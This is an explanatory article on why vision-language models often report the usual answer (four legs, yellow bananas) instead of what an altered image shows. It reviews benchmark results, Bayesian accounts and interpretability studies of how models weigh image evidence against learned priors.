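# When multimodal AI answers from memory instead of from the image: consequences for trust in medicine, inspection and accessibility

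## What does it mean for a model to answer from memory instead of from the image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on VLMs, and people use them to read charts, describe photographs and comment on medical scans. Sometimes a VLM answers a question about an image from what it learned in training, with little or no use of the image itself. For example, a VLM shown a picture of a dog with five clearly visible legs and asked "How many legs does this animal have?" will usually answer "four".

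Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, made pictures like this by using an image generator to add a leg to ordinary animals, and kept only those in which a human checker could clearly see the extra leg. All five models they tested answered that a five-legged puma had four legs, and across 68 such mammals the models counted the legs correctly 2.5% of the time. The models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. They recognised the puma and answered with the number of legs they had learned pumas have.

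### How a vision-language model works

Most VLMs join two networks that were originally trained separately. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, the same sort of network that runs a text-only chatbot, produces the answer. A small network between them, the projector, converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the converted pieces of the picture (image tokens) come first in a single sequence, followed by the pieces of the question (text tokens, each a word or part of one). The language model predicts the answer from the whole sequence, one token at a time.

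According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches until 256 tokens remain. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so a dog's fifth leg may occupy only a few tokens.

The order of training matters too. Developers usually start from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a two-stage recipe in which developers first train only the projector, keeping the language model fixed, and then tune the system on images paired with instructions. Other developers mix images into the training earlier, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues think that strong expectations from text may carry over either way. Text contains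 many visual facts (chickens have two legs, the American flag has 13 stripes), and a model can learn them without seeing any pictures. So the part of the system that picks the answer can already make good guesses about most familiar things before it receives an image.

### Priors, evidence and grounded answers

A *prior* is what a model's training makes it expect before it takes the image into account, such as "dogs have four legs". *Visual evidence* is the content of the image that bears on the question. If the question is how many legs a dog in a photo has, the visual evidence is the legs, not the grass or the collar. A *grounded answer* depends on the visual evidence and changes with it. A *prior-driven answer* follows the prior and would be the same if the visual evidence were different or absent.

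These definitions depend on what the model would have answered if the picture were different, not on whether its answer is right. A model that says an ordinary dog has four legs is correct, but its answer may still be prior-driven. To distinguish prior-driven answers from those based on the image, researchers use *counterfactual images*, which they make or edit so that the correct answer differs from the usual one.

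Models can have different priors about the same question. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, asked each model multiple-choice questions without the images and treated its answers as its prior. Agreement between models was below 80%, so an image that contradicts one model's prior may fit another's.

The leg question says "this animal" and never mentions a dog, so the model has to recognise the dog in the picture before it can use the fact that dogs have four legs. A prior-driven answer can thus draw quite heavily on the image without using the part that bears on the question. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a study of 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, checked this by replacing names such as "parrot" with "animal" in its questions. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that recognising the subject in the picture is enough to bring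 in the usual count.

### How a strong prior can outweigh clear evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining expectation with evidence, describes how the two ought to meet:

P(answer | image, question) ∝ P(image | answer, question) × P(answer | question)

The last term, the prior, is how probable each answer is before the image is considered. The middle term, the likelihood, measures how well the image fits each answer. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we multiply the two numbers for each candidate answer, then scale the results to add up to one.

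Suppose that "four" and "five" are the only candidates. Training has given "four" a prior of 0.999 and "five" a prior of 0.001. Suppose also that the picture is 100 times as probable if the dog has five legs as if it has four. Only that ratio counts, so the likelihoods can be 1 and 0.01:

- four: 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999
- five: 1 × 0.001 = 0.00100

After scaling, "four" has a probability of about 91% and "five" about 9%. "Four" remains more likely because the prior favoured it by 999 to 1, while the evidence favoured "five" by only 100 to 1.

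Answering "four" is not a mistake if the image really favors "five" by only 100 to 1. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) explains that any visual system needs priors because many different scenes can produce the same image, and the likelihood alone cannot choose between them. If a dog stands side-on and one leg is hidden, the sensible answer is still four. But five legs in plain view should count for far more than 100 to 1. At 10,000 to 1, "five" would be about ten times as likely as "four". A model that still answers "four" to such a picture has either extracted much less from the image than it contains or given what it extracted too little weight.

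Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, built that second possibility into the formula. They work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition, and let each source of evidence carry a weight:

log-odds of an answer = prior log-odds + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

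With both weights at one, this is Bayes' rule, assuming that text and image are independent evidence. An image weight of one half takes the square root of the odds from the image, so evidence of 10,000 to 1 counts as only 100 to 1, and the model again answers that the dog has four legs.

The formula predicts real models fairly well. Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 questions, each with a text passage and an image that supported different answers. For example, a passage might describe a grey sky while the photograph showed a blue one. For four small open models, they measured which answer the model preferred with neither source, with the passage alone and with the image alone, and used these measurements to predict its preference when given both. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one corrupted source and tested them on cases with both a garbled passage and a blurred image.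 The prediction accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. A simpler rule, in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, accounted for 45 to 61%. Blurring the image moved answers away from it, and on scanned documents a mild blur switched one model from the image's answer to the passage's.

These tests mainly set the image against a passage in the prompt, and memory entered only as the model's starting preference. A good fit shows that the model answers as if it added up weighted evidence, not that it computes such a sum. Still, the formula shows that a prior can decide the answer in more than one way.

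### Four faults that look alike

People say that a model "didn't look at the picture" when they may mean any of four things.

A model can answer when no image is present. If an upload fails, for example, the model may still confidently describe a picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) named such a description a "mirage". The model has no visual evidence, so its answer must come from the wording of the question and from training.

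A model can *override an image that is present*. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blue banana that a model calls "yellow". The study compared ten vision-language models' internal activity for an altered picture with their activity for the normal one. The difference was about as large when a model gave the usual colour as when it gave the colour shown. The models had therefore registered the altered colour even when they answered with the usual one.

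Or the model can *fail to resolve a detail*. The fifth leg is too small or too blurred, or it disappears when patches are averaged, so it never reaches the language model in usable form. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such failures by degrading pictures step by step with blur, noise and compression until a model no longer recognised a subject it had recognised before. The prior may well fill the gap, but a sharper image would fix this kind of failure, though not the banana error.

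*Hallucination* is the broad term for any content that the image or the facts do not support. Answering "four" for the five-legged dog is a hallucination, and so is adding a bicycle to an empty street, though the bicycle need not come from any particular prior. Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations because a hallucinating model fills in false details about a real input, whereas in a mirage the input itself is imaginary. That distinction is partly a matter of how one chooses to define the terms. It matters more that a prior-driven answer can happen to be right, in which case it is not a hallucination and a count of hallucinations will miss it.

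### Why one wrong answer does not reveal its cause

If a model answers "four" when a picture shows five legs, we can't tell why from the answer alone. The picture may have failed to load, the fifth leg may have blurred into the fourth, or the model may have registered five legs and given the usual number. The model's own explanation is little help, because Asadi and colleagues found that models' descriptions of images they were never given read just like their descriptions of real ones.

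Running the question again without the image gives more evidence of whether the model used it, though not proof. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Mirage Probes*. If the model gave the same answer in much the same words with and without the image, they labelled the answer mirage-like. If the model responded without the image that it could not answer, they counted the original answer as using the image. If it answered confidently both times but differently, they called the case ambiguous, because the image might have informed the answer given with it or merely prompted a different guess. Even matching answers are only a proxy for ignoring the image, because an image can confirm what a model would have guessed.

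A model that misses one leg of a five-legged dog answers "four", and so does a model that answers from memory without counting. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues therefore say that their measure of bias only partly separates the two. Alzahrani and colleagues also used larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads, where a small miscount is unlikely to explain the answer "one". Across 16 models, 77% of the wrong answers on altered images were exactly the usual count. Poor counting should have scattered the errors more widely. This is good evidence that the models as a group were answering from memory, but it cannot settle whether any single error came from memory.

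Finding the cause of a single wrong answer requires follow-up questions. In an example from Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, a model said a photographed palace was in Beijing, when it was the Mukden Palace in Shenyang. Asked whether the picture showed the Mukden Palace, the model said no, it was the Forbidden City. Another wrong answer was about the native range of a moth. The model did recognise the species, so it had either failed to recall the fact or never learned it. To find out which, the researchers asked the question again with the subject's name written out.

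### Early evidence from visual question answering

Researchers first found the problem in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering free-form questions about photographs. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined questions that were asked about many different images and found that, for 56% of them, a typical model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that, in the main dataset of the time, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "yes" was right for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". People had written the questions while looking at the image, and they seldom asked about things that were not in it. Goyal and colleagues therefore had workers find, for each question, a similar image with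 a different answer. The accuracy of the model that had won that year's VQA competition dropped from 60% to 54% on the balanced data. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the training and test questions still shared the same common answers, so a model that guessed those answers kept much of its advantage. When the questions were redistributed so that the common answers differed between training and test, the accuracy of the same type of model fell from 60% to 36%.

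These datasets did not solve the problem, because balancing reduces what a model can gain from the patterns in one dataset, while a modern VLM gets its expectations from text at large. Even in 2016, the workers could find no second image for 22% of the questions, in part because some answers, such as a banana that is not yellow, rarely appear in photographs. Priors are strongest in those cases. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) concludes that VLMs still tend to ignore the image when they answer questions. Ma and colleagues found this in all 24 models they tested. GPT-5.5 did best, but in 26% of the cases where the image called for a different answer, it kept the one it had given without the image.

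## How often do current models report what is usual instead of what is shown?

The rate depends heavily on which pictures a test uses and how the testers choose them. Published average accuracies on altered pictures range from about 17% to about 60%, and only part of that range reflects differences between models.

### The 2025 baseline

The five-legged puma comes from VLMBias, an image set that Vo and colleagues first released in 2025. Its 1,392 images consist of 464 different pictures on seven subjects, with each picture at three sizes. For the animals, an OpenAI model listed well-known species, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then tried four times to add a leg. Image generators also altered car and shoe logos. The researchers drew the other five subjects with code, so those pictures contain exactly what they specified.

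Earlier tests often put the misleading idea into the question. One asked "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" about a picture in which the cat was the smaller animal. A wrong answer may result as much from that wording as from the model's memory of cats and mice. Vo and colleagues wanted questions that a person might ask about any picture, so they used "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal". For Nike shoes, they wrote "stylized curves" because "swoosh" would have identified the brand.

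The five models were among the strongest of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They scored 100% on 66 unmodified pictures but averaged 17.05% on the altered set. Their *bias rate* on the altered set, meaning the share of answers that were wrong because they gave what is usual, was 75.7%.

| Subject | What the researchers changed | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
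| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | One element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | In half the pictures, the true answer reversed | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

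The overall average combines different kinds of test. The illusions use yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%, and half of the illusion pictures are unaltered originals. The researchers invented the grid patterns, so models could not have memorised them, and the expectation comes from the neighbouring cells instead. On just the five subjects whose usual answer is a fact about the world, the models were on average right 9% of the time and gave the usual answer 87% of the time.

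People can see the extra legs, though not always at a glance. Vo and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 participants for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. With 0.2 seconds, participants counted correctly on half of the altered pictures and gave the usual number on about a third. With two seconds, they counted correctly on 94%. The models, which had no such time limit, scored 2%. Their errors were consistent rather than random. When the researchers ran two of the models five times on everything, about 93% of the answers to a given question agreed. Tripling the width of the images raised average accuracy only from 15% to 18%.

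### From 17% to 60%

Those scores are now out of date. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 31%. It counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but animals' legs only 5%. In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 Google model, on VLMBias and reported a score of 60.3%.

The 17.05% covers the two counting questions, while the 60.3% also includes a yes-or-no question such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", to which the right answer for an altered picture is "no". The five older models scored 25.1% on that third question. Including it, with one yes-or-no question for every two counting questions, would raise their average to only about 20%. The averaging method could also matter, because the illusions have more pictures than any other subject. Weighting every picture equally, instead of every subject, gives the older models about 22% on the counting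 questions.

So such scoring differences cannot explain most of the rise. The likely reason is that models have improved, but the pictures have been online since 2025, and a model released in 2026 may have trained on them.

### CounterCount: half right when the count is unusual

Plain miscounting may also lower scores on VLMBias, where some counts are large (a Go board has 19 lines each way). In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues kept most counts small and often changed them by more than one, as in a cottage with three chimneys. The dataset has 554 pairs of images, covering 379 subjects in 17 categories. Google's image model Nano Banana drew a normal version of each subject and then altered one part of it. A person checked every pair and had the failures redrawn.

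The main test was multiple choice, with four options that always included the number shown and the usual number. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, 39.1% of answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave another wrong number. The usual number therefore made up 77% of errors, as mentioned earlier, compared with the third expected if models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Results were similar when models had to supply the number themselves, with 46.8% of answers correct and 39.3% giving the usual number.

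Humans scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. Each answer was the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a screening test, so the figures show that the pictures are clear, but a single hurried viewer would probably do somewhat worse. The screening test included six altered pictures, which warned people that they might see odd counts. The models had no warning, but this explains little of the gap, because their accuracy rose only to 53.8% when the researchers told them that some images were altered.

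A model's score on normal pictures does not reliably predict its score on altered ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures.

The subject also made a large difference. On altered insects and similar creatures, models were right 20% of the time and gave the usual count 73% of the time. On altered buildings, they were right 82% of the time and gave the usual count 9% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect if priors cause the errors, because the number of chimneys varies from cottage to cottage, while insects all have the same number of legs. But legs are also harder to count. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, and some of that decline must be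 miscounting. Accuracy did not fall this way on the normal pictures, since a model that knows how many legs a spider has doesn't need to count them.

In their main runs, Alzahrani and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens and switched off *reasoning*, the mode in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This matters for interpreting the results, because many people use these models with reasoning on. When the researchers turned it on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by about four points. In the original VLMBias test, the three models that reasoned before answering scored between 16% and 20%, and the two that did not scored 14% and 17%. Reasoning made little difference overall in that generation of models, though it helped with the chess pieces.

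### Missing parts are worse than extra ones

Models gave the usual count in 64 to 67% of cases when the alteration in CounterCount removed something, such as one leg of a four-legged animal, and in 22 to 36% when it added something, such as two more tails. Accuracy was low on pictures with a true count of zero or one, most of which are removals, even though there was almost nothing to count.

The researchers had made sure that the altered area was in full view, and it did not mislead people. This counts against one possible reason for the difference, which is that a missing leg could be hidden behind another, while two extra tails could not be explained that way.

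On the patterned grids in VLMBias, models were also less accurate when Vo and colleagues had removed a mark from a cell (17% correct) than when they had added a mark or swapped one for another shape (28%).

### SABRE-Prior: hard cases, chosen because they are hard

The lowest recent scores come from SABRE-Prior, a test that Lan and colleagues built in 2026. It has four parts of 100 cases each. In the first, an unexpected object replaces an expected one in a busy scene. In the second, a familiar object has the wrong material, such as a furry ceramic mug. The third uses unusual counts, such as a chair with five legs. The fourth asks about things the picture cannot show, such as the contents of a closed box, and the correct choice is "unknown". The six models' average accuracy over the four parts was 22.6%, ranging from 17.8% for Grok 4.3 to 31.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

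These scores do not mean that models get three quarters of unusual pictures wrong, because Lan and colleagues removed every candidate question that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly. Human reviewers then checked what was left. This filtering can greatly lower other models' scores. Suppose that two models each answer 95% of 1,000 candidates correctly, and the filter keeps only the 50 that the first model failed. If the second model also fails 35 of those, it scores 30% on the finished test, compared with 95% on the original candidates.

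A perfect filter would have left Gemini 3.5 Flash with a score of zero. It scored 22.3%, presumably because reviewers corrected some questions and repaired some images after the filtering, or because its answers vary between runs. The results for the other five models are more informative because those models had no part in the filtering. They still scored below 32%, which means that models from different companies tend to fail on the same pictures.

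The individual questions in the first part also bear on missing objects. In one case, a warehouse shelf holds a roll of masking tape in the first picture and a bagel in its place in the second. The researchers asked about both pictures whether the tape was visible and whether a bagel was visible, and a case counted as correct only if all four answers were right. Average accuracy by that rule was 4.2%. For the five models outside the filter, the separate answers were as follows:

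- In the altered pictures, they correctly reported the new object 70% of the time.
- In the altered pictures, they correctly said that the expected object was absent 14% of the time.
- In the original pictures, they correctly said that the unexpected object was absent 78% of the time.

The models usually reported the bagel and then said that the tape was there too. A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain this, because the same models mostly said "no" when asked about a bagel that was not there. They made errors when the absent object belonged in the scene. The filter will have exaggerated the difference, since it favoured the cases that were hardest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that model never detected that the expected object was gone.

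Reasoning was also off here for at least Gemini, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5, and every model had instructions to answer without explaining.

### Do larger and newer models do better?

The evidence on model size conflicts. Vo and colleagues compared a small and a large model from each of two open families. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy fell from 17% with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 14% with 72 billion, while the bias rate, the share of answers that gave what is usual, rose from 53% to 68%. In Pixtral, accuracy barely changed and the bias rate rose from 59% to 72%. The share of other wrong answers fell by about 40% or more in both families.

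Alzahrani and colleagues found the reverse in most of their open model families, where larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the usual count less often. Gemma 3 was the exception. One plausible explanation is that larger models both store more knowledge about the world and extract more from an image, and that the balance between the two depends on how developers trained them. The families in CounterCount are mostly newer than those in VLMBias, so the training may well have changed. Results from Moondream, a much smaller model with 2 billion parameters, also support this explanation. Moondream can list the coordinates of each item it is asked to find, and Vo and colleagues used the length of that list as its count. It scored 33% on VLMBias, well above all five large commercial models.

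Newer models generally do better. VLMBias provides the longest comparison on the same pictures. Models from early 2025 scored 17%, GPT-5 scored 31%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60% under slightly different scoring. The improvement is uneven, since Grok 4 came out the same summer as GPT-5 but scored 18%.

The newest models in CounterCount are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026. There appear to be no public results on these three tests for the strongest public models of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The trend on VLMBias suggests that they would score better, especially with reasoning on. But the problem may remain, since Sonnet 5 was wrong on more than half of the altered pictures despite being nearly perfect on normal ones.

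### From artificial pictures to ordinary use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from constructed pictures. To show that a model ignores a fifth leg, a researcher needs two pictures that are identical except for that leg, and such pairs of photographs hardly exist. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also uses counterfactual images, in five domains, and sorts answers into correct, biased and other.

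Models did just as badly on the flags and game boards in VLMBias, which were made with code. This is evidence against the worry that image generators leave odd traces that confuse models. Lan and colleagues also altered 20 real photographs in the same way as their generated pictures of unusual counts. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 6 of the 20 right, or 30%, compared with 26% on the generated pictures. The similarity is reassuring, but with only 20 photographs the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The photographs were also still edited, and none of the three tests used unedited photographs of things that are really unusual.

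The larger difficulty is that a bias rate describes only unusual pictures, and most pictures are not unusual. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows an unexpected count, and a model gives the usual count for 39% of those, as in CounterCount. It would give about four wrong answers in 10,000 photographs, and most users would never see one. Now suppose people send the model pictures because they suspect something is wrong, and they are right one time in five. The same model would then give about 800 wrong answers in 10,000.

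## Why do models fall back on memory when the evidence is in the image?

The usual explanation is that training rewards a correct prediction no matter how the model reached it. A VLM learns by predicting the next word of correct answers, so if the wording of a question is enough to predict the answer, using the image does little to improve the prediction.

### Training rewards right answers, however the model gets them

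Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put this idea into mathematical form and present it as a hypothesis. For each training example, the model's penalty (its loss) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it:

average loss ignoring the image − average loss using it = I(answer; image | question)

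The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question gives. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 dogs in the training images have four visible legs and the rest have five. A model that ignores the image and gives "four" a probability of 0.999 has an average loss of about 0.011 bits, while a model that counts perfectly has a loss of zero. If the question is instead about the colour of a car, and eight colours are equally common, ignoring the image adds 3 bits of loss, more than 250 times as much. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to use the image for car colours but hardly at all for counting legs.

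The formula compares ideal models and does not show which one training will produce. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that training favours the one that ignores the image. The language model already guesses so well from text that using images better would reduce its training error only slightly. Training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for answering as if it had the right one.

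One of their experiments fits this account. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on ordinary examples, in which every picture matched its question, and then tested it with blank and wrong pictures. The share of responses that treated these pictures as valid evidence rose from 45% to 96%, even though accuracy on the right pictures improved from 49% to 56%. But instructing the original model to answer directly also raised the share to 90%, so much of the increase may come from a habit of giving short answers without caveats. The experiment also used pictures with no relevant evidence, which is a somewhat different problem from a picture of a five-legged dog, where the evidence is visible.

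Ben-Levi and colleagues make a similar guess about reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model produces whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. They think models learn the easiest way to reach a right answer.

### The evidence often reaches the language model

If training is the cause, the image encoder may be working well while the language model makes poor use of its output. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) cites earlier findings that VLMs perform much worse than their own image encoders at classifying pictures and estimating depth.

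Researchers examine the language model's internal activity to see where the information goes. The model processes its input in a series of layers, often about 30 in a small model. Every token has a list of numbers, its *activation*, which each layer updates using information from earlier tokens. *Attention* is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes. The model produces its answer from the last token's activation.

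The test with "animal" in place of "parrot" suggested that models give the usual count because they recognise the subject in the picture. If so, making the subject harder to recognise should help. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the counted parts, so the animal was harder to recognise but its legs could still be counted. Across 16 models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points and the share of usual answers fell by 4.8 points. The gain is small, but blurring could not completely prevent recognition, since a leg or a feather can reveal the animal by itself.

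The researchers also measured attention from the last token to the counted parts. Those parts received 35% more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and 20% more in Gemma 3 4B. The extra attention may not have caused the correct answers, because clear parts might both attract attention and be easy to count. To test this, the researchers increased the attention to those parts in 14 open models, and accuracy rose by 3.3 points. The change added no information to the picture, so some of the evidence for the right count was already available to the model. But the change corrected only a few of the errors, even though the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model, so low attention is probably a small part of the explanation.

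The evidence is clearer for colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read an object's colour from the activations of ten models. The classifiers did well using activations from a tenth of the way through the layers, and almost perfectly by the middle. They were also about as confident on pictures a model got wrong as on those it got right.

### Testing whether a model uses the information

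A classifier can find information that the model never uses. *Activation patching* tests whether the model uses it. Researchers run a model twice on slightly different inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and let the second run continue. If the answer changes, the copied activations affect the answer.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from a model's run on a picture of a yellow banana into its run on a picture of a blue one. Copying all tokens at one middle layer switched the answer to the usual colour in 60 to 84% of cases, depending on the model. Copying only the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while copying only the text tokens or only the last token had almost none. So the answer depends on colour information in the image tokens. But copying all the image tokens amounts to swapping the picture partway through, so the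 experiment cannot explain why a model that still has the blue banana's activations says "yellow".

Zhang (2026) argues in *Encoded but Disconnected* that models often encode the right information from the image but don't use it to answer. When three small models wrongly reported whether an object was in a picture, their middle layers favoured the right answer in 68 to 91% of cases. Patching those layers at single token positions corrected at most one error in 50. However, each patch came from a picture for which the opposite answer was correct. On a yes-or-no question, that opposite answer is the wrong one the model had just given, so the patch had little chance of correcting it. The patching result is therefore weak evidence that models don't use what their middle layers contain.

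### When the image wins and memory should

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues used patching to study how a model switches between image and memory. They showed five open models pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The picture stayed the same, so any difference between the two runs came from the question.

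They then copied the last token's activation from one run into the other, layer by layer. Activations from the "here" run could switch the answer to blue at an earlier layer than activations from the "usually" run could switch it to red. The gap ranged from 3 to 19 layers, depending on the model. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models establish visual information first and that memory enters later, as an override.

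The override depends on a small share of a model's *attention heads*, the units in each layer that gather information from other tokens in parallel. The researchers identified between 2.5 and 4.8% of all heads as important to the choice, most of them in the second half of the network. When they switched off the heads that promoted the choice, 68 to 96% of the "usually" answers changed to the colour in the picture, but at most 7.5% of the "here" answers changed. They found mostly the same heads with a different set of odd pictures, such as a snowman in a desert, though the effect was smaller and each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

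On this account, a model reports the image unless something brings in memory. That seems to contradict the previous section, but these models often relied too much on the image. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they were right at least 91% of the time if shown a normal picture. With a recoloured picture, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models often gave the colour in the picture. The question was about general knowledge, so the picture should have made no difference.

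So VLMs are poor at *arbitration* (deciding which of two sources should determine the answer) and do not simply prefer memory. On recoloured objects from the same collection, the smaller models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested favoured the colour shown in 58 to 96% of cases and the usual colour in most of the rest. The same kind of picture can produce errors in both directions. The strength of the evidence probably matters too. A strawberry's colour covers much of the picture, while a fifth leg covers little of it, which may be why models answer from memory more often when asked about legs.

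This explanation has an important gap, because Lietzow and colleagues examined only examples in which a model had answered both questions correctly. Their experiments show how a model uses memory when it should, but whether the same heads are involved when a model wrongly says that a five-legged dog has four legs remains to be tested. The heads may also respond partly to the word "usually". When the researchers kept the question fixed and changed the picture, switching off the heads they identified altered up to 41% of the "here" answers. That is well below the effect on the "usually" answers, but the two are less cleanly divided than the main result suggests.

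### Are there two kinds of ungrounded answer?

So far, "memory" has meant a fact such as "strawberries are red". Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that models also answer from a kind of imagined picture. In what they call *textual bias*, the model works out the answer from the question's wording without using visual information. In a *spurious image*, the question leads the model to build an internal representation of a picture it does not have, which it then describes in its answer. For example, a question about pneumonia might lead the model to represent a typical X-ray of an infected lung. The difference would matter when trying to fix the problem, since removing wording that gives away the answer from training data could reduce textual bias but would not stop a model from producing spurious images.

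They first tested whether a model's activations reveal that an answer is mirage-like, meaning nearly the same with and without the image. They reworded each question four times and selected pairs in which one wording led to a mirage-like answer and the other did not, so the picture was the same and the question almost the same. Classifiers trained on the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, identified the mirage-like answers 57 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read only the words of the responses usually did worse.

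Another version, which used the difference between activations with and without the image, reached 97% on one set of radiology questions. That score is less impressive than it seems because the researchers had used the same kind of comparison to label the answers.

The evidence for two separate kinds of mirage-like answers comes from differences between sets of questions. These answers were easiest to detect on the radiology questions, and 98% of the radiology questions that produced them seemed impossible to answer from the text alone. On two other sets, the share was 50 to 58%. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the radiology answers come mainly from spurious images, while the other sets mix both kinds and so give a less distinct signal.

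But nearly all the radiology questions needed the image, including those that did not produce mirage-like answers. A model can also guess "yes" to a question about pneumonia based on how often that is the answer, without imagining a lung. Training the classifier only on questions that needed the image did not help on the other two sets either, although it should have if those questions mostly produced one kind of mirage. The researchers call the division a hypothesis and say that testing it will require interventions such as patching.

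### Does long reasoning draw attention away from the image?

Several studies suggest that models make more of these mistakes when they reason before answering. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five tests of perception. They also paid less attention to the image and more to the instructions, and this shift grew as their reasoning got longer.

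Later work confirms that attention to the image declines. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that it peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then falls steadily, while attention to the model's own text rises. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) had people mark the part of each picture needed to answer the question, and tested three small reasoning models on three sets of questions. In all nine combinations, attention to the marked parts fell by 53 to 91% between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer.

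Some of this decline is arithmetic. Attention weights add to one, so each new token tends to reduce the image's share. Suppose an image takes 256 tokens and the question 50, and the model attends equally to every token. The image's share of attention falls from 84% at the start to 11% after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, even though the model still gives each image token as much weight as each text token.

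Paying less attention to the image does not always make answers worse. A model may read the numbers off a diagram, write them down, and then work from what it wrote. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the image halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy on hard visual mathematics problems only from 43.1% to 40.9%. This result alone doesn't show whether the model had already written down what it needed or had barely used the image in the first place.

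The type of task helps to separate these possibilities. Raghu and Pandev found that confident answers with little attention to the image were risky when a question required the model to keep looking at it, but not when the question was mainly symbolic. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) likewise found that reasoning has greater drawbacks on problems that depend heavily on visual detail than on visually simple ones such as geometry. Attention is only a modest warning sign, though. When Raghu and Pandev used it to reject suspicious answers, the error rate among the remaining answers fell by at most 1.9 percentage points.

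The length of the reasoning matters too. When Liu and colleagues varied how long the same models reasoned, accuracy generally rose at first and then fell, and the best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. Leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy. So the claim that longer reasoning makes models use the image less holds only past a certain point.

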